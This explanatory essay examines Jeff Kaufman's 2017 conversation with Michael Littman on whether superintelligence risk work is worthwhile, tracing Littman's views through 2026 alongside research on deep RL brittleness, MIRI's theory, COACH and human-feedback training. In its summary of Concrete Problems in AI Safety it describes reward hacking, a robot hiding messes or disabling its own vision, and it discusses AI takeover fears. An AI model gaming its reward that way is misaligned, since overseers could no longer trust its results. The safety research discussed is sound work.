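# Jeff Kaufman's 2017 conversation with Michael Littman on superintelligence risk

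## What was the conversation, and why did Kaufman seek it out?

In early July 2017 Jeff Kaufman, a programmer and blogger, talked with Michael Littman, a professor of computer science at Brown University, about whether it made sense to work on the long-term dangers of artificial intelligence. Littman did not think so, and Kaufman wanted to better understand why. Kaufman posted a seven-paragraph account, *Conversation with Michael Littman* (2017), on 9 July. The conversation was part of a project that took up most of his month, in which he read about AI risk, interviewed people on different sides of the question and posted what he learned as he went.

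Kaufman's subject was superintelligence risk, the risk of catastrophe from AI that is smarter than humans. He also used the term AGI (artificial general intelligence) for machines that are as smart as humans. In *Superintelligence Risk Project: Conclusion*, Kaufman (2017) traced the danger mainly to the difficulty of specifying what people actually care about. He quoted a version of this point from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley. When a system optimises a function of *n* variables but its objective depends on only *k* of them, where *k* is smaller than *n*, it will often push the remaining variables to extreme values. If people care about one of those variables, they may badly dislike the solution. Kaufman also illustrated the point with a game in which one player names something to optimise for, and the other works out how pursuing it single-mindedly would lead to a world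 the first player never wanted. He did not think this was much of a problem yet, since in 2017 it was hard to get AI systems to do anything at all.

Littman thought people would probably build AGI eventually, but that it was very far off, both in years and in the conceptual work remaining. He did not believe current techniques could get there without new discoveries about intelligence. He therefore thought nobody could work productively on superintelligence risk yet, and he doubted that the untested deductions of people who were trying amounted to progress. He thought research on telling machines what we want was well worth doing for its present uses, but not as preparation for an AGI whose form nobody could foresee.

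### Two groups who disagreed

Kaufman came to the subject through effective altruism (EA), a movement whose members try to use evidence and argument to work out where their money and working lives will do the most good. Many effective altruists he respected had recently decided that AI risk was the best place for their efforts. 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice within the movement, ranked it first on its list of global issues. But Kaufman had a lot of friends in machine learning (ML), the branch of AI in which systems learn from data, and none of them thought the risk was worth working on now. In *Looking into AI Risk*, the 26 June post that announced the project, Kaufman called this level of disagreement "very strange, and kind of worrying".

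Kaufman thought he was well placed to look into the disagreement because he was close to both groups, had a programmer's technical background, and had some free time. If he still believed afterwards that AI risk was a poor field to work in, he might convince others, and some of the people 80,000 Hours was steering into the field could do something else. If he changed his mind, he might persuade some of his machine learning friends, and he would have to consider whether to do such work himself. He acknowledged that he might never find the root of the disagreement, or might convince nobody but himself.

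The stakes were mostly careers, and the money involved was still modest a year later. In *How sure are we about this AI stuff*, the researcher Ben Garfinkel (2018) said that only about 5% of grants from the Open Philanthropy Project, the leading funder in the area, went to risks from AI.

Kaufman did not start out neutral. The word "still" in his first scenario gives that away, and a footnote in Kaufman's *Conversation with Dario Amodei* (2017) refers back to his own reasons, from 2015, for doubting that mathematical work on AI safety would be productive. Littman would make a closely related complaint, so on that point the interviewer already leaned the interviewee's way. (He has moved a good distance since. Kaufman (2026), in *Why I'm Scared About AI*, describes himself as "pretty scared".)

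### The reading list and the five questions

Kaufman planned to read for background, talk to a lot of people and write things up. His reading began with an 80,000 Hours article on the control problem and a popular explainer from the blog Wait But Why. Next came *Superintelligence*, a 2014 book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that did much to shape the debate, and *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and others that treated safety as ordinary machine learning research. The reading also included essays by Eliezer Yudkowsky, Paul Christiano and Scott Alexander, who all took the risk seriously. Kaufman later added more titles, several suggested by readers.

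Kaufman himself saw that the list was one-sided. Every author on it thought AI risk should be a priority except Maciej Ceglowski, whose talk *Superintelligence: The Idea That Eats Smart People* (2016) came last. Ceglowski opens with the physicists at Los Alamos, who checked whether an atomic bomb might set fire to the atmosphere and could trust their answer because they understood nuclear reactions fairly well. But Ceglowski was speaking to a web conference, and Kaufman lacked written explanations from machine learning experts of why they gave AI risk a low priority. He asked his readers for such pieces, "if they exist". His friends' opinion was common in the field, but he had little writing that argued for it, so he would have to ask someone for the argument.

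By 3 July the few days he had set aside had turned into something larger. Kaufman (2017), in *Superintelligence Risk Project*, reported that he had applied for an EA grant and expected to spend about a month. (He later withdrew the application, after the phone interview stage.) He had finished about two thirds of the suggested pieces, or nearly all of them by word count, because Bostrom's book is so long. He had talked to one person from each camp. And he had five guesses, which he called very preliminary, about where the disagreement might lie:

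- How likely is it that today's approaches, with fairly simple extensions and a great deal of scaling, will be enough for AGI?
- Is it worth solving problems that are probably not the right ones? Work on controlling current systems might teach researchers enough to leave them better placed once they can see what AGI will look like.
- Does safety need a strong theoretical foundation, or will an engineer's understanding do, the kind that lets people get useful work out of a technology?
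- How similar is all this to normal engineering, and how far can we rely on companies wanting their AI systems to do as they intend?
- Will machine learning researchers take the risk seriously as AGI gets closer? Perhaps they think only that nobody can work on it productively yet, or perhaps they think it will never be a real problem.

Four of the five questions came up with Littman in some form, but the one about companies is missing from the notes. Kaufman had already asked Amodei, then a research scientist at OpenAI, about it, and Amodei's answer persuaded him that it was the wrong way to think about the matter, as he explained in *Superintelligence Risk Project Update* (2017).

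The question about theory mostly concerned the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, which pursued theoretical research called "agent foundations" on how an ideal AI should reason and make decisions. In Kaufman's summary, the view behind this research is that nobody can make AGI safe without first understanding what intelligence is, how to make decisions and how to handle logical uncertainty (roughly, doubt about consequences of one's knowledge that one has not yet worked out).

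Kaufman thought the best statement of the case came from Daniel Dewey, a program officer at the Open Philanthropy Project. In the version Kaufman reproduces, the argument begins with the claim that people will be unable to intervene in many plausible advanced systems once those systems are capable enough. Designers who have no satisfying account of how such a system should reason will probably make many mistakes, and even minor ones are likely to be catastrophic. The designers therefore need a deep understanding of what they are doing before they build it. The argument does not depend on any particular failure, because it is about mistakes nobody has thought of. Dewey had reservations about the position he was summarising, and Kaufman was not optimistic about MIRI's path after reading Dewey's post. But before the project, Kaufman had not seen anyone set out another technical approach to the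 problem. The machine learning researchers he interviewed also associated the field with MIRI, Bostrom and Yudkowsky, if they knew of it at all.

### Why Littman was worth asking

Kaufman never explained how he chose Littman, beyond saying that Littman saw no value in long-term AI risk work. But Littman was a good choice because he specializes in reinforcement learning, which means training a system by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Somebody has to decide what earns the reward, so people in this field have to deal with the difficulty of stating a goal correctly, and Littman told Kaufman that he was working on this problem. Kaufman also asked whether existing methods might be enough for AGI, and named reinforcement learning and deep neural networks as examples. Littman could answer from his experience building reinforcement learning systems.

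Littman was already a longtime researcher when Kaufman spoke with him in 2017. According to the Wikipedia article *Michael L. Littman*, he wrote his doctoral thesis, *Algorithms for sequential decision-making*, in 1996 and has taught at Brown since 2012. He later served a three-year term as a division director at the National Science Foundation, and in July 2025 he began the new job of associate provost for artificial intelligence at Brown (Baek, 2025, in *Man + Machine*; The Brown Daily Herald, *Singer, unicycler and computer scientist*, 2025).

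Littman was also on record as a sceptic. In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a group concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, published an open letter that prompted alarming headlines. Littman responded in *'Rise of the Machines' is Not a Likely Future*, an opinion piece for the website Live Science, that a world in which superintelligent machines enslave or destroy humanity is "purely science fiction". He did not dispute Bostrom's description of current and near-future technology, but he objected to the next step in Bostrom's scenario, the "intelligence explosion", in which programs as intelligent as humans improve themselves extremely fast.

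Littman had two main objections. The first was that faster computers take more than ingenuity, because someone has to manufacture them at exponentially rising cost, and quantum physics limits how quickly a transistor can work. The second was that most problems we associate with human intelligence are, Littman wrote, "NP-complete", a class for which nobody has found a method that stays fast as the problems grow. Humans get by, he argued, by reasoning about a cartoonish model of the part of the world that interests them, which loses some accuracy.

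The point about manufacturing is a fair objection to anyone who simply extrapolates a curve of computer speed, but the point about computation is weaker. Littman's own example, factoring large numbers, is not known to be NP-complete, and most specialists doubt that it is. More importantly, a machine could also use shortcuts, and it would only need better ones than ours, not exact solutions, to be dangerous.

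Kaufman had asked his readers to send him pieces in which machine learning experts explained why the worry was misplaced. Littman's op-ed does this, but it is not on Kaufman's list. It is also much more combative than what Littman told him two years later. The positions are compatible, since a person can expect human-level machines one day and still reject the runaway improvement that is supposed to follow. But the op-ed disputes whether the catastrophe could happen at all, while in the conversation Littman mostly disputed whether anyone could usefully prepare for it.

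### What kind of document the notes are

Kaufman calls his text a summary of what he learned, like his earlier notes on Amodei. He wrote it a few days after the conversation and gives Littman's opinions almost entirely in his own words. The exception is a footnote quoting four sentences from an email Littman sent afterwards, all about what Littman saw as the mistake of extrapolating from more computation to more intelligence.

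In his notes, Kaufman reports Littman's worry that the AI risk community makes deductions without testing them in the world, then writes, "Since we can't tell if that's progress, it probably isn't." It is unclear from that sentence whose inference this is. When Kaufman reused the passage in September, he added the words "he argues", which shows that the thought was Littman's, though the phrasing may still be Kaufman's own.

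Kaufman asked questions and did not argue a case of his own. He asked what Littman thought of "Prosaic AGI", a term he had heard from Paul Christiano for reaching AGI with current techniques. He asked whether Littman's complaint about untested deductions was aimed at MIRI, and Littman replied that MIRI was an example of the approach he doubted, but that he wasn't trying to single it out. Kaufman also brought up *Concrete Problems*, which Littman had only skimmed. Last, he asked what people should work on if AGI needed only more engineering. Kaufman used these positions, which were other people's, to find where Littman disagreed with Amodei and Christiano. The notes contain no rebuttals, but this doesn't show that Kaufman had no objections or that Littman couldn't have answered them.

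Like everyone Kaufman interviewed, Littman could choose between no write-up, an anonymous one and one under his own name, and he could make that choice at any time, even after Kaufman had drafted the text. One interviewee went back and forth with Kaufman until the draft reflected their views accurately, then decided against publishing it in any form. The notes from Littman's conversation carry his name, so he agreed to a named write-up, but Kaufman does not say whether Littman went over the wording line by line.

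These terms probably made people franker, but they also limited what was made public. The index of Kaufman's AI posts, *Posts :: airisk*, lists only four conversations, with Amodei, Littman, an AI professor named Bryce Wiedenbeck and one anonymous researcher. In September Kaufman thanked fifteen people by name for their help, plus several more who had spoken to him anonymously. Some of the fifteen may only have commented on his posts, but he clearly held more conversations than he published. His mid-July update, *Superintelligence Risk Project Update II* (2017), mentions three other machine learning researchers, one of whom he hoped to write up. Readers therefore can't tally researchers' views from the published conversations, and mostly have to take Kaufman's word that machine learning researchers were generally negative about MIRI's approach. Littman is the only one he names as an example.

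## Why did Littman think AGI was many breakthroughs away?

Littman thought AGI would probably come one day, though he was curious whether machines could achieve human-style intelligence at all. He expected AGI to take a long time, but he put more emphasis on the technical and conceptual work that people would have to do first.

According to Kaufman's notes, Littman did not think Prosaic AGI was possible. He said that researchers still had to understand deep conceptual issues, and that he became less impressed with deep learning once he started working in it. Kaufman does not record which conceptual issues Littman meant, which is a serious gap because the whole estimate depends on them. Littman's complaint about deep learning is more specific and easier to check. Another of Kaufman's interviewees, who stayed anonymous, thought the main limits were hardware and data.

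### Results that depended on the settings

When Littman tried to replicate deep learning results, he often found that they depended on several parameters being in just the right range. Outside that range, the systems did much worse. Kaufman gives no examples, but two months later Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, measured this kind of brittleness in Littman's subfield.

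Henderson and colleagues took four popular algorithms and trained them to control simulated bodies, mainly a one-legged "hopper" and a two-legged "half-cheetah". Each algorithm learns a policy, which here is a neural network that chooses the body's next action based on what it senses. They scored each policy by the reward the body collected. They changed one setting at a time, left the others at their defaults, and trained for two million steps. They averaged the results of five runs that differed only in the random seed, the number that fixes a program's random choices.

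In one comparison they changed only the size of the policy network. An algorithm called PPO scored 2,790 on the hopper with two layers of 64 units, but only 61 with layers of 400 and 300. On the half-cheetah, its score fell from 2,201 to minus 1,180. PPO is supposed to keep each change to the policy small, but the average update moved the policy about 33 times as far with the large network, which partly explains the drop. Enlarging the network may therefore also require retuning the limit on updates or the learning rate. A related algorithm, TRPO, did slightly better on the hopper with the larger network, scoring 2,909 instead of 2,828.

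TRPO's scores also varied by implementation. Three existing implementations, all with the same small network, scored 1,939, 834 and 205 on the half-cheetah. Henderson and colleagues also ran TRPO ten times, changing only the random seed, and split the runs into two groups of five. The groups' average learning curves differed so much that a standard test gave a p-value of 0.0016, meaning that so large a gap would be very unlikely if both groups came from the same distribution. Ten runs can be split into two groups of five in 126 ways, so one striking split shows that such a gap is possible but is little evidence of how often it occurs. Still, *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018) points out that every deep reinforcement learning paper Henderson and colleagues had reviewed, including their own, used five seeds or fewer.

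These numbers support what Littman had noticed in his own hands-on work, but they give much weaker support to his conclusion that AGI was many breakthroughs away. A brittle technology may need a deep new idea, or it may just need better defaults, more runs and a bigger budget, and the numbers don't show which. They also come only from reinforcement learning, so they don't show how fragile the rest of deep learning was.

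### Is intelligence something you can have more of?

In an email afterwards, Littman argued more generally that people worried about AI risk were making "a deeply unsubstantiated leap" from more raw computation to much more of whatever makes intelligence powerful. Extrapolation works well in physics, he wrote, where physicists can infer the structure of distant galaxies or work out what happens when more energy or gravity collects in one place. But he thought it was a mistake to treat intelligence as this sort of physical quantity, because we easily misread our own introspections about it and the science of how people produce new ideas is very young.

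This is a good reason for doubt, but if nobody understands intelligence well enough to predict that more computation will produce it, nobody can rule that out either. The email supports the view that we can't tell. Littman had made a stronger claim to Kaufman, that current techniques would not lead to AGI.

Since the conversation, researchers have found that language models get better at predicting text along fairly smooth curves as developers add computation and data. That alone would not answer Littman, who could reply that predicting text is not the same as intelligence. The gains would have to show up in abilities that people care about, including on unfamiliar problems, and someone would have to forecast them before building the larger system. Researchers would also have to show that computation produced the gains, which is hard because developers change their methods from one model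 to the next. Even then, the curve would cover only the range people had tested, and the worry about superintelligence concerns what happens beyond it.

Part of this did happen, and Littman has acknowledged it. In April 2025, on the technology podcast Digital Disruption (*AI Expert Dr. Michael Littman*, 2025), he described asking the person who first taught him machine learning why nobody in the class had seen that predicting the next word accurately enough might make a machine sound intelligent. The answer, he said, was that they hadn't believed it. They lacked the data and computing power to try it, and "we were just thinking too small". He also credited Alan Turing, a founder of computer science, with sketching a machine in the 1940s that would learn from experience like a baby, and with estimating how powerful the computers would need to be. Littman counted this extrapolation from computing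 power to intelligence as a success.

Asked about AGI on the same podcast, Littman mentioned boosters who think we only need to build a bigger machine, and said that this "may be true". He thought we might create AGI by accident, but would more likely fall well short because we don't know what lies ahead. If Kaufman's paraphrase is accurate, Littman had moved in eight years from "not possible" to "possible but unlikely".

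### How fast could a machine improve itself?

Kaufman's notes do not address this question, but Littman had answered it twice before. While at Rutgers University, before moving to Brown in 2012, he replied to written questions about AI risk. He gave a 10% chance of roughly human-level machine intelligence by 2050, 50% by 2062 and 90% by 2112.

These dates are unreliable. Littman said that you learn more from surveys of this kind about researchers' state of mind than about the future, and the 2050 figure was mostly a joke. It came from 3-SAT, the logic puzzle of deciding whether some way of setting *n* true-or-false variables satisfies a given formula. Trying every combination takes about 2ⁿ steps. Over the decades researchers had found methods that take *c*ⁿ steps, for smaller and smaller values of *c*, and when Littman plotted those values by date, a straight line through them dropped below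 1 in 2050. Past that point big puzzles would take less time than small ones, which is absurd. He said he put little stake in predicting the future from a graph like that, and it illustrates what he later objected to in the email.

He was firmer in doubting rapid self-improvement. He put the chance that a human-level machine would make itself massively superhuman within hours or days at "epsilon", or essentially zero, and within five years at 1%. He did not believe that introspection, even at a superhuman level, could greatly speed up gains in intelligence. He thought a mind gets better by trying things in the world and seeing what works. A model of the world is excellent for proposing solutions but not enough to evaluate them. Five years would at least leave time for some experiments.

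Readers objected that such a machine would have its own blueprint, more memory and computing power than any person, and direct access to its code. It would still need to test its ideas, so the objection doesn't refute Littman's point. But tests vary enormously in length. A drug trial takes years, while a computer can often check a proof in moments and can run a changed program at once. Littman's argument is therefore strong for anything that depends on slow physical feedback and weak where a computer can supply the feedback. Experiments in AI research mostly run on computers too, although large ones take a lot of time and money.

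In his 2015 op-ed, Littman had relied on NP-completeness to rule out an intelligence explosion. NP is the class of problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution quickly, meaning in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. The NP-complete problems, such as 3-SAT, are the hardest in the class, and a fast method for solving any one of them would yield a fast method for every problem in NP. Most computer scientists believe no such method exists.

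The standard reply is that NP-completeness describes the worst case, meaning how long a method takes to solve every instance exactly, including the hardest, as instances grow. It does not limit how well a method does on the instances that come up in practice. Chip designers routinely give computers formulas with many thousands of variables, and the computers solve many of them because real formulas tend to have structure that a program can exploit. Approximate answers are also often good enough. Nobody has worked out perfect play for Go on a full-sized board, but in 2016 the program AlphaGo won four of five games against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players.

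The op-ed adds that no computer could accurately simulate reality faster than reality itself. That is plausible for a simulation of everything, but useful prediction rarely requires one. An astronomer, for example, can predict an eclipse centuries ahead without simulating the sun.

### What Littman has said since

In September 2021, a panel of 17 experts chaired by Littman published an assessment for the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), a long-term project at Stanford. The assessment, *Gathering Strength, Gathering Storms* (Littman, Ajunwa and colleagues, 2022), answered 14 questions, including one about general AI. In that answer, AI100's *SQ5. What are the prospects for more general artificial intelligence?*, the panel called transformers "a promising tool" for building more general systems. A transformer is a neural network suited to long sequences such as text,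 and it can learn by filling in missing pieces of its examples, without people having to label them. The panel nonetheless judged the newest methods to be "only early steps". It thought they mainly lacked common sense: background knowledge of the world, a grasp of causes, and the ability to draw analogies. It suggested that machines might never acquire this without a closer connection to the physical world. The panel also did not expect superintelligent machines to take over, according to Brown University's *New report assesses progress and risks of artificial intelligence* (2021).

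ChatGPT came out fourteen months later, and it seems to have surprised Littman, as it did most people. When the National Science Foundation invited him to run its AI division in 2022, he thought he had missed the really exciting time, which for him was 2016. But "AI had not finished having its moment when I got here," he told Baek.

In early 2023, Littman described one of the missing pieces in Brown University's *Are AI chatbots off the rails*. He said that chatbots had broad exposure to human knowledge but no goals, that programs that play video games had limited goals but no such knowledge, and that nobody knew how to combine the two. But he was more confident than Kaufman had found him in 2017 that this could be done in principle. He said that intelligence is a computational process, so a computer can carry it out, and that we really could have a human-like machine.

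Two years on, he told Digital Disruption that the horizon for AI, which had always been ten years away, really did seem to have shrunk, which he called "stunning". But he had found another gap. A model learns a great deal in its initial training and can use what someone tells it during a conversation, but it has no way of learning in between. Littman said that AI systems couldn't yet pick up how an organisation works and still know it six months later, as a new employee does. That summer, in Brown University's *Q&A with Michael Littman* (2025), he said the technology was "still not showing deep insight", though its broad competence made it a powerful tool.

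He has also softened towards people who fear a takeover. In 2015 he called the prospect "purely science fiction", but on the podcast he accepted that it was possible in principle. He declined to call the worry irrational, since some very close colleagues were working on it. He still thought it was overblown, and said that fear is a poor motivator for creative work.

Littman gave his most recent account in October 2026, in Scallan's *From teaching machines to teaching people* (2026). He said neural networks had made the old problems of reinforcement learning "more solved in a practical sense" without making them any better understood. In his view, the systems need exhausting amounts of data and do not make the creative leaps that animals can. More data would not be enough, he said, and "there has to be something else". He thought work on robots that could find their way around someone's house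 was still very far behind, and that even a warehouse full of robots would learn too slowly and meet too many special cases.

Littman made an exception for mathematics, where a system can prove a theorem, a computer can verify the proof, and the system can learn from the outcome. He said this approach had been "quite effective". That understates the results in a year when AI has proved conjectures that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. Those proofs are also hard to reconcile with a lack of deep insight, unless insight means something other than finding proofs that experts could not.

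### Have the breakthroughs already happened?

The record is more mixed outside mathematics. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from daily work at the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, although the two were roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmarks. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble identifying the key findings. This is close to what Littman means when he says creative leaps are missing.

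The same tests also show how quickly such a gap can shrink. A few weeks earlier, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) had reported that the best models, including Fable 5.2's immediate predecessor, averaged 65%. In a previous attempt by one of Epoch's researchers, AI had failed every task. Hong and colleagues also write that benchmark scores run ahead of useful work partly because benchmarks tend to cover tasks that are easy to grade. A system can also learn from its own results most easily on those tasks, so Littman's distinction between mathematics and household robots helps explain the gap.

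Ethan Mollick, a business professor who had early access to Fable 5.2, considers it "almost" AGI in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026). He defines AGI as matching most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people do on a computer. This definition leaves out physical work and dealing with other people, so it sets a lower bar than Kaufman's, which was machines as smart as humans. Mollick still found important areas where the model fell well behind people, but no longer because of simple errors.

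Today's systems rely on three developments that were new or still to come when Littman and Kaufman talked. Researchers at Google had introduced the transformer only weeks before. Pretraining on enormous amounts of text followed, and later came reasoning training, in which a model works through problems and is rewarded for correct answers. Reasoning training is a form of reinforcement learning, so today's systems still combine the two techniques that Kaufman named. The models in Epoch's tests also gather information and use tools to complete a job, which goes some way towards joining knowledge to goals, as Littman wanted in 2023.

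If these count as the breakthroughs Littman said were missing, he was right that the techniques of 2017 needed something more, but the breakthroughs came much faster than "very far off" suggests. If they were only engineering, AI has come a very long way without the conceptual progress he thought it needed. His own remark that the old problems are more solved but no better understood points to the second reading, which is more damaging to his 2017 argument.

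Littman can still say that the hardest part lies ahead. A fair test would be whether models can learn on the job and retain what they learn. If larger models trained in much the same way acquire this ability, the case for further breakthroughs will lose one of its best examples. Littman will have been right about at least one breakthrough if the ability turns out to require a new idea.

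## Does it follow that nothing useful could be done yet?

According to Kaufman's notes, Littman concluded that nobody could work productively on superintelligence risk yet because AGI was still many breakthroughs away. Later in the conversation, he gave a reason why this distance mattered: we don't know anything yet about what AGI would look like.

Littman's conclusion follows from that reason only if what researchers learn today will not carry over to a machine they can't foresee. Neither he nor Kaufman stated this assumption. Someone could agree that AGI needs a dozen new ideas and still expect some present knowledge to apply to it, such as knowledge about the people who will give the machine its instructions.

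Safety work is less urgent if AGI is technically distant. Dario Amodei told Kaufman that if AGI needs many new breakthroughs or far more computing power, researchers are more likely to have time for balanced progress. If it needs only scaling and extensions of existing methods, he thought the risk was much higher. Littman, however, was claiming that the work could not succeed at all.

### Theory that nobody can test

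Littman criticises untested deductions, with MIRI as his example, and moves quickly from saying we can't tell whether this work is progress to saying it probably isn't. The second claim is a reasonable bet if most theorising without feedback goes nowhere. But some of the work could be checked, because MIRI's researchers could prove theorems about an ideal reasoner and other people could verify the proofs. In 2017, nobody could check whether the theorems were relevant to the machines people would eventually build.

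Daniel Dewey had the same doubt. He granted that, besides guarding against irreversible design mistakes, agent foundations was a kind of basic science, which has often uncovered important truths nobody could have predicted. But he had found no case of anyone using a complete axiomatic description of an AI system to design a real one or fix its problems. The nearest thing was AIXI, a mathematical definition of an ideal agent that no computer could run. Two accomplished machine learning researchers had told him only that it was a useful source of inspiration.

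Few AI researchers outside MIRI were keen on the approach either. Dewey's employer had asked seven computer science professors, a graduate student and its own advisers to assess some of MIRI's papers, and judged afterward that the research had little potential compared with other safety work. Dewey estimated that a mature version of the theory had about a 20% chance of significantly helping people build safe advanced AI if researchers did little other safety work. He lowered this to about 10% once he allowed for other approaches.

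Nate Soares, who ran MIRI, replied with an example from ordinary software. In the early 1970s, the designers of the C programming language chose to mark the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of storing its length. The decision seemed small, but it has caused security holes ever since. Soares thought that designers of AGI could make similar mistakes early on. His example also supports Littman's view a little, because programmers learned how harmful the choice was by using C for decades.

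Dewey still thought useful work could be done. He favoured funding MIRI's theory at roughly its existing scale, and he was more hopeful about systems that learn to reason from human examples and feedback. Much of his remaining confidence in the theory came from the possibility that advanced AI would not look much like the machine learning of 2017, which is awkward for Littman, who expected exactly that. If AGI depends on ideas nobody has had yet, a theory that isn't tied to any current technique becomes more attractive. Littman rejected theory because nobody could test it, and he thought experiments on current systems wouldn't help because AGI would be different. These objections are consistent, but together they rule out almost any early work on a distant technology, so his case depends heavily on his assumption about how much would carry over from current systems to AGI.

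### Five problems and a cleaning robot

Kaufman next asked Littman about a much more practical programme. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, described five ways in which a machine learning system could cause accidents, and illustrated them with an imaginary robot that cleans an office:

- **Negative side effects.** The robot knocks over a vase because that lets it clean faster, and nobody thought to mention vases.
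- **Reward hacking.** A robot rewarded for an office free of messes covers them up, or switches off its own vision so that it can't find any.
- **Scalable oversight.** People can't check every decision, so the robot has to learn from limited feedback that a stray sweet wrapper is rubbish and a stray phone is not.
- **Safe exploration.** The robot should experiment with ways of mopping, but never by putting a wet mop in an electrical socket.
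- **Robustness to distributional shift.** Habits that work in an office may be dangerous on a factory floor.

Olah (2016) announced the paper in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, which called these "minor issues today, but important to address for future systems". Amodei and colleagues framed their examples around reinforcement learning and supervised learning (training on labelled examples), but they expected similar issues to arise in other kinds of AI. Littman, who had only skimmed the paper, implicitly assumed the opposite. Amodei and colleagues did not prove their claim, and their best argument for it concerned side effects. Knocking over furniture is bad whatever job a robot has, so a robot that learns to avoid it in one job might also avoid it in another. This makes transfer between tasks plausible, but transfer to AGI would be a much larger step.

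Littman liked the part of this programme about specifying goals, though only for its present uses.

His research at the time shows what he meant. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017), with Littman as the senior author, examines how people train a machine by praising and scolding it. The researchers asked online volunteers to teach a virtual dog to cross a grid without walking on certain cells, but the dog's behaviour was fixed in advance. For two rounds some volunteers saw a bad dog, some a mediocre one and some a good one, and in the third round every dog took the same mediocre route. On a scale from −50 to 50, volunteers who had seen the bad dog gave the first step of that route an average of 9.8, compared with −18.3 from those who had seen the mediocre dog and −10.8 from those who had seen the good dog.

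So people don't hand out points for an action according to a fixed table. They react to whether the learner is improving. MacGlashan and colleagues captured this with a quantity called the advantage:

*A*(*s*, *a*) = *Q*(*s*, *a*) − *V*(*s*)

Here *V*(*s*) is the future reward a learner can expect from situation *s* if it carries on as usual, and *Q*(*s*, *a*) is what it can expect if it first takes action *a*. The difference, called the advantage, shrinks to zero as a good action becomes a habit, much as trainers praise a dog less once it has learned a trick. Their algorithm, COACH, treats each piece of human feedback as an estimate of the advantage and adjusts the machine's behaviour accordingly. One of the researchers used it to teach a small wheeled robot five behaviours, such as following a ball, in under two minutes each. An earlier algorithm, which treats feedback as a fixed score,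 learned the three simpler behaviours but failed on the two that the trainer taught in stages.

The robot test was a demonstration by an expert, and the algorithm had flaws. In *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021), again including Littman, found that COACH could behave sub-optimally under each of three kinds of feedback. They proposed a new version and proved that it would converge. But the dog experiment mainly tells us about people. Any machine that learns from human approval, whatever its design, will have to cope with the way humans give it. Littman's own work is therefore a small counterexample to the idea that we can't learn anything relevant before we know what AGI looks like.

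### Amodei's case for starting early

Amodei, whom Kaufman had interviewed a few days before publishing the Littman notes, began from the same research problem and reached the opposite conclusion. He divided intelligence into three parts: predicting what will happen, acting on the predictions, and having complex goals. Researchers had put most of their effort into prediction and action, which made sense because many hard problems, such as winning at Go, have goals that are easy to state. For other problems, people may recognise a good solution but be unable to define it as a reward. In 2017 this mostly limited where people could apply machine learning. Amodei feared that if prediction and action got far enough ahead, people would reach AGI with little experience of specifying complex goals, and get them wrong.

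He also thought safety research should be valuable as ordinary machine learning, even to someone with no interest in the long term. That would ground it and give researchers feedback on what worked. Kaufman asked why altruists needed to fund it, since companies also want their systems to work as intended. Amodei answered that companies will tend to underinvest because the work is difficult and its benefits are greater in the long run than the short run. There were also more promising directions than researchers to follow them, so a lot depended on what individual researchers found interesting.

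Both men wanted experiments instead of theory without empirical grounding, and both thought specifying goals was a good problem and were working on it. They disagreed about whether the results would still matter once AGI arrived, and therefore about whether the field needed more of this work than it would do anyway.

### A test of what carries over

Amodei gave Kaufman an example of the research he wanted, a paper published only weeks earlier. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained systems on tasks without showing them any reward. A person watched pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and picked the better clip. One neural network learned to predict those choices, and a second learned to behave in ways the first would score highly. These steps ran at the same time, so people kept judging new behaviour as it appeared.

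The predictor gives every moment of a clip a reward. If the rewards add up to *R*₁ for one clip and *R*₂ for the other, the model puts the chance that a person prefers the first clip at

*P* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*R*₁ − *R*₂))

Equal totals give a probability of 50%, and a lead of one point gives about 73%. Training adjusts the rewards until these probabilities fit the choices people made. Christiano and colleagues also allowed for a 10% chance that the person had answered at random.

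With about 700 comparisons, the method nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on eight simulated robotics tasks. Results on seven Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons each, were more mixed. The system never got past the first level of Q*bert, but it beat ordinary training in the driving game Enduro, because people rewarded any progress towards passing other cars. Christiano and colleagues also taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips with 900 comparisons in less than an hour, and it is unclear how anyone would write a reward for a backflip by hand. Each result with real human feedback came from a single run, which is weak evidence because Henderson and colleagues found that the random seed alone can change the outcome in this field.

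The paper cites COACH and explains that its approach would not scale because COACH learns only while a person is giving feedback, and an Atari game can take thousands of hours of practice. Christiano and colleagues instead trained a network to predict the person's judgments, so people had to judge less than 1% of what the system did. But the predictor created a new problem. In one test, they replaced the human judges with a program that knew the true reward. When they collected all the program's comparisons at the start, the predictor learned only part of that reward. In Pong, some systems trained this way learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and played endless identical rallies.

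Five years later, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) applied the same method to OpenAI's language model GPT-3. Forty contractors wrote examples of good answers and ranked the model's own answers. A reward model learned to predict the rankings, and the language model was then trained to score well on those predictions using PPO, one of the algorithms Henderson and colleagues had found sensitive to its settings. People preferred the answers of the resulting model, InstructGPT, to those of the original GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time. They even preferred a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. On tasks that called for using only the supplied text, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. The reinforcement learning stage took less than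 2% as much computation as training GPT-3.

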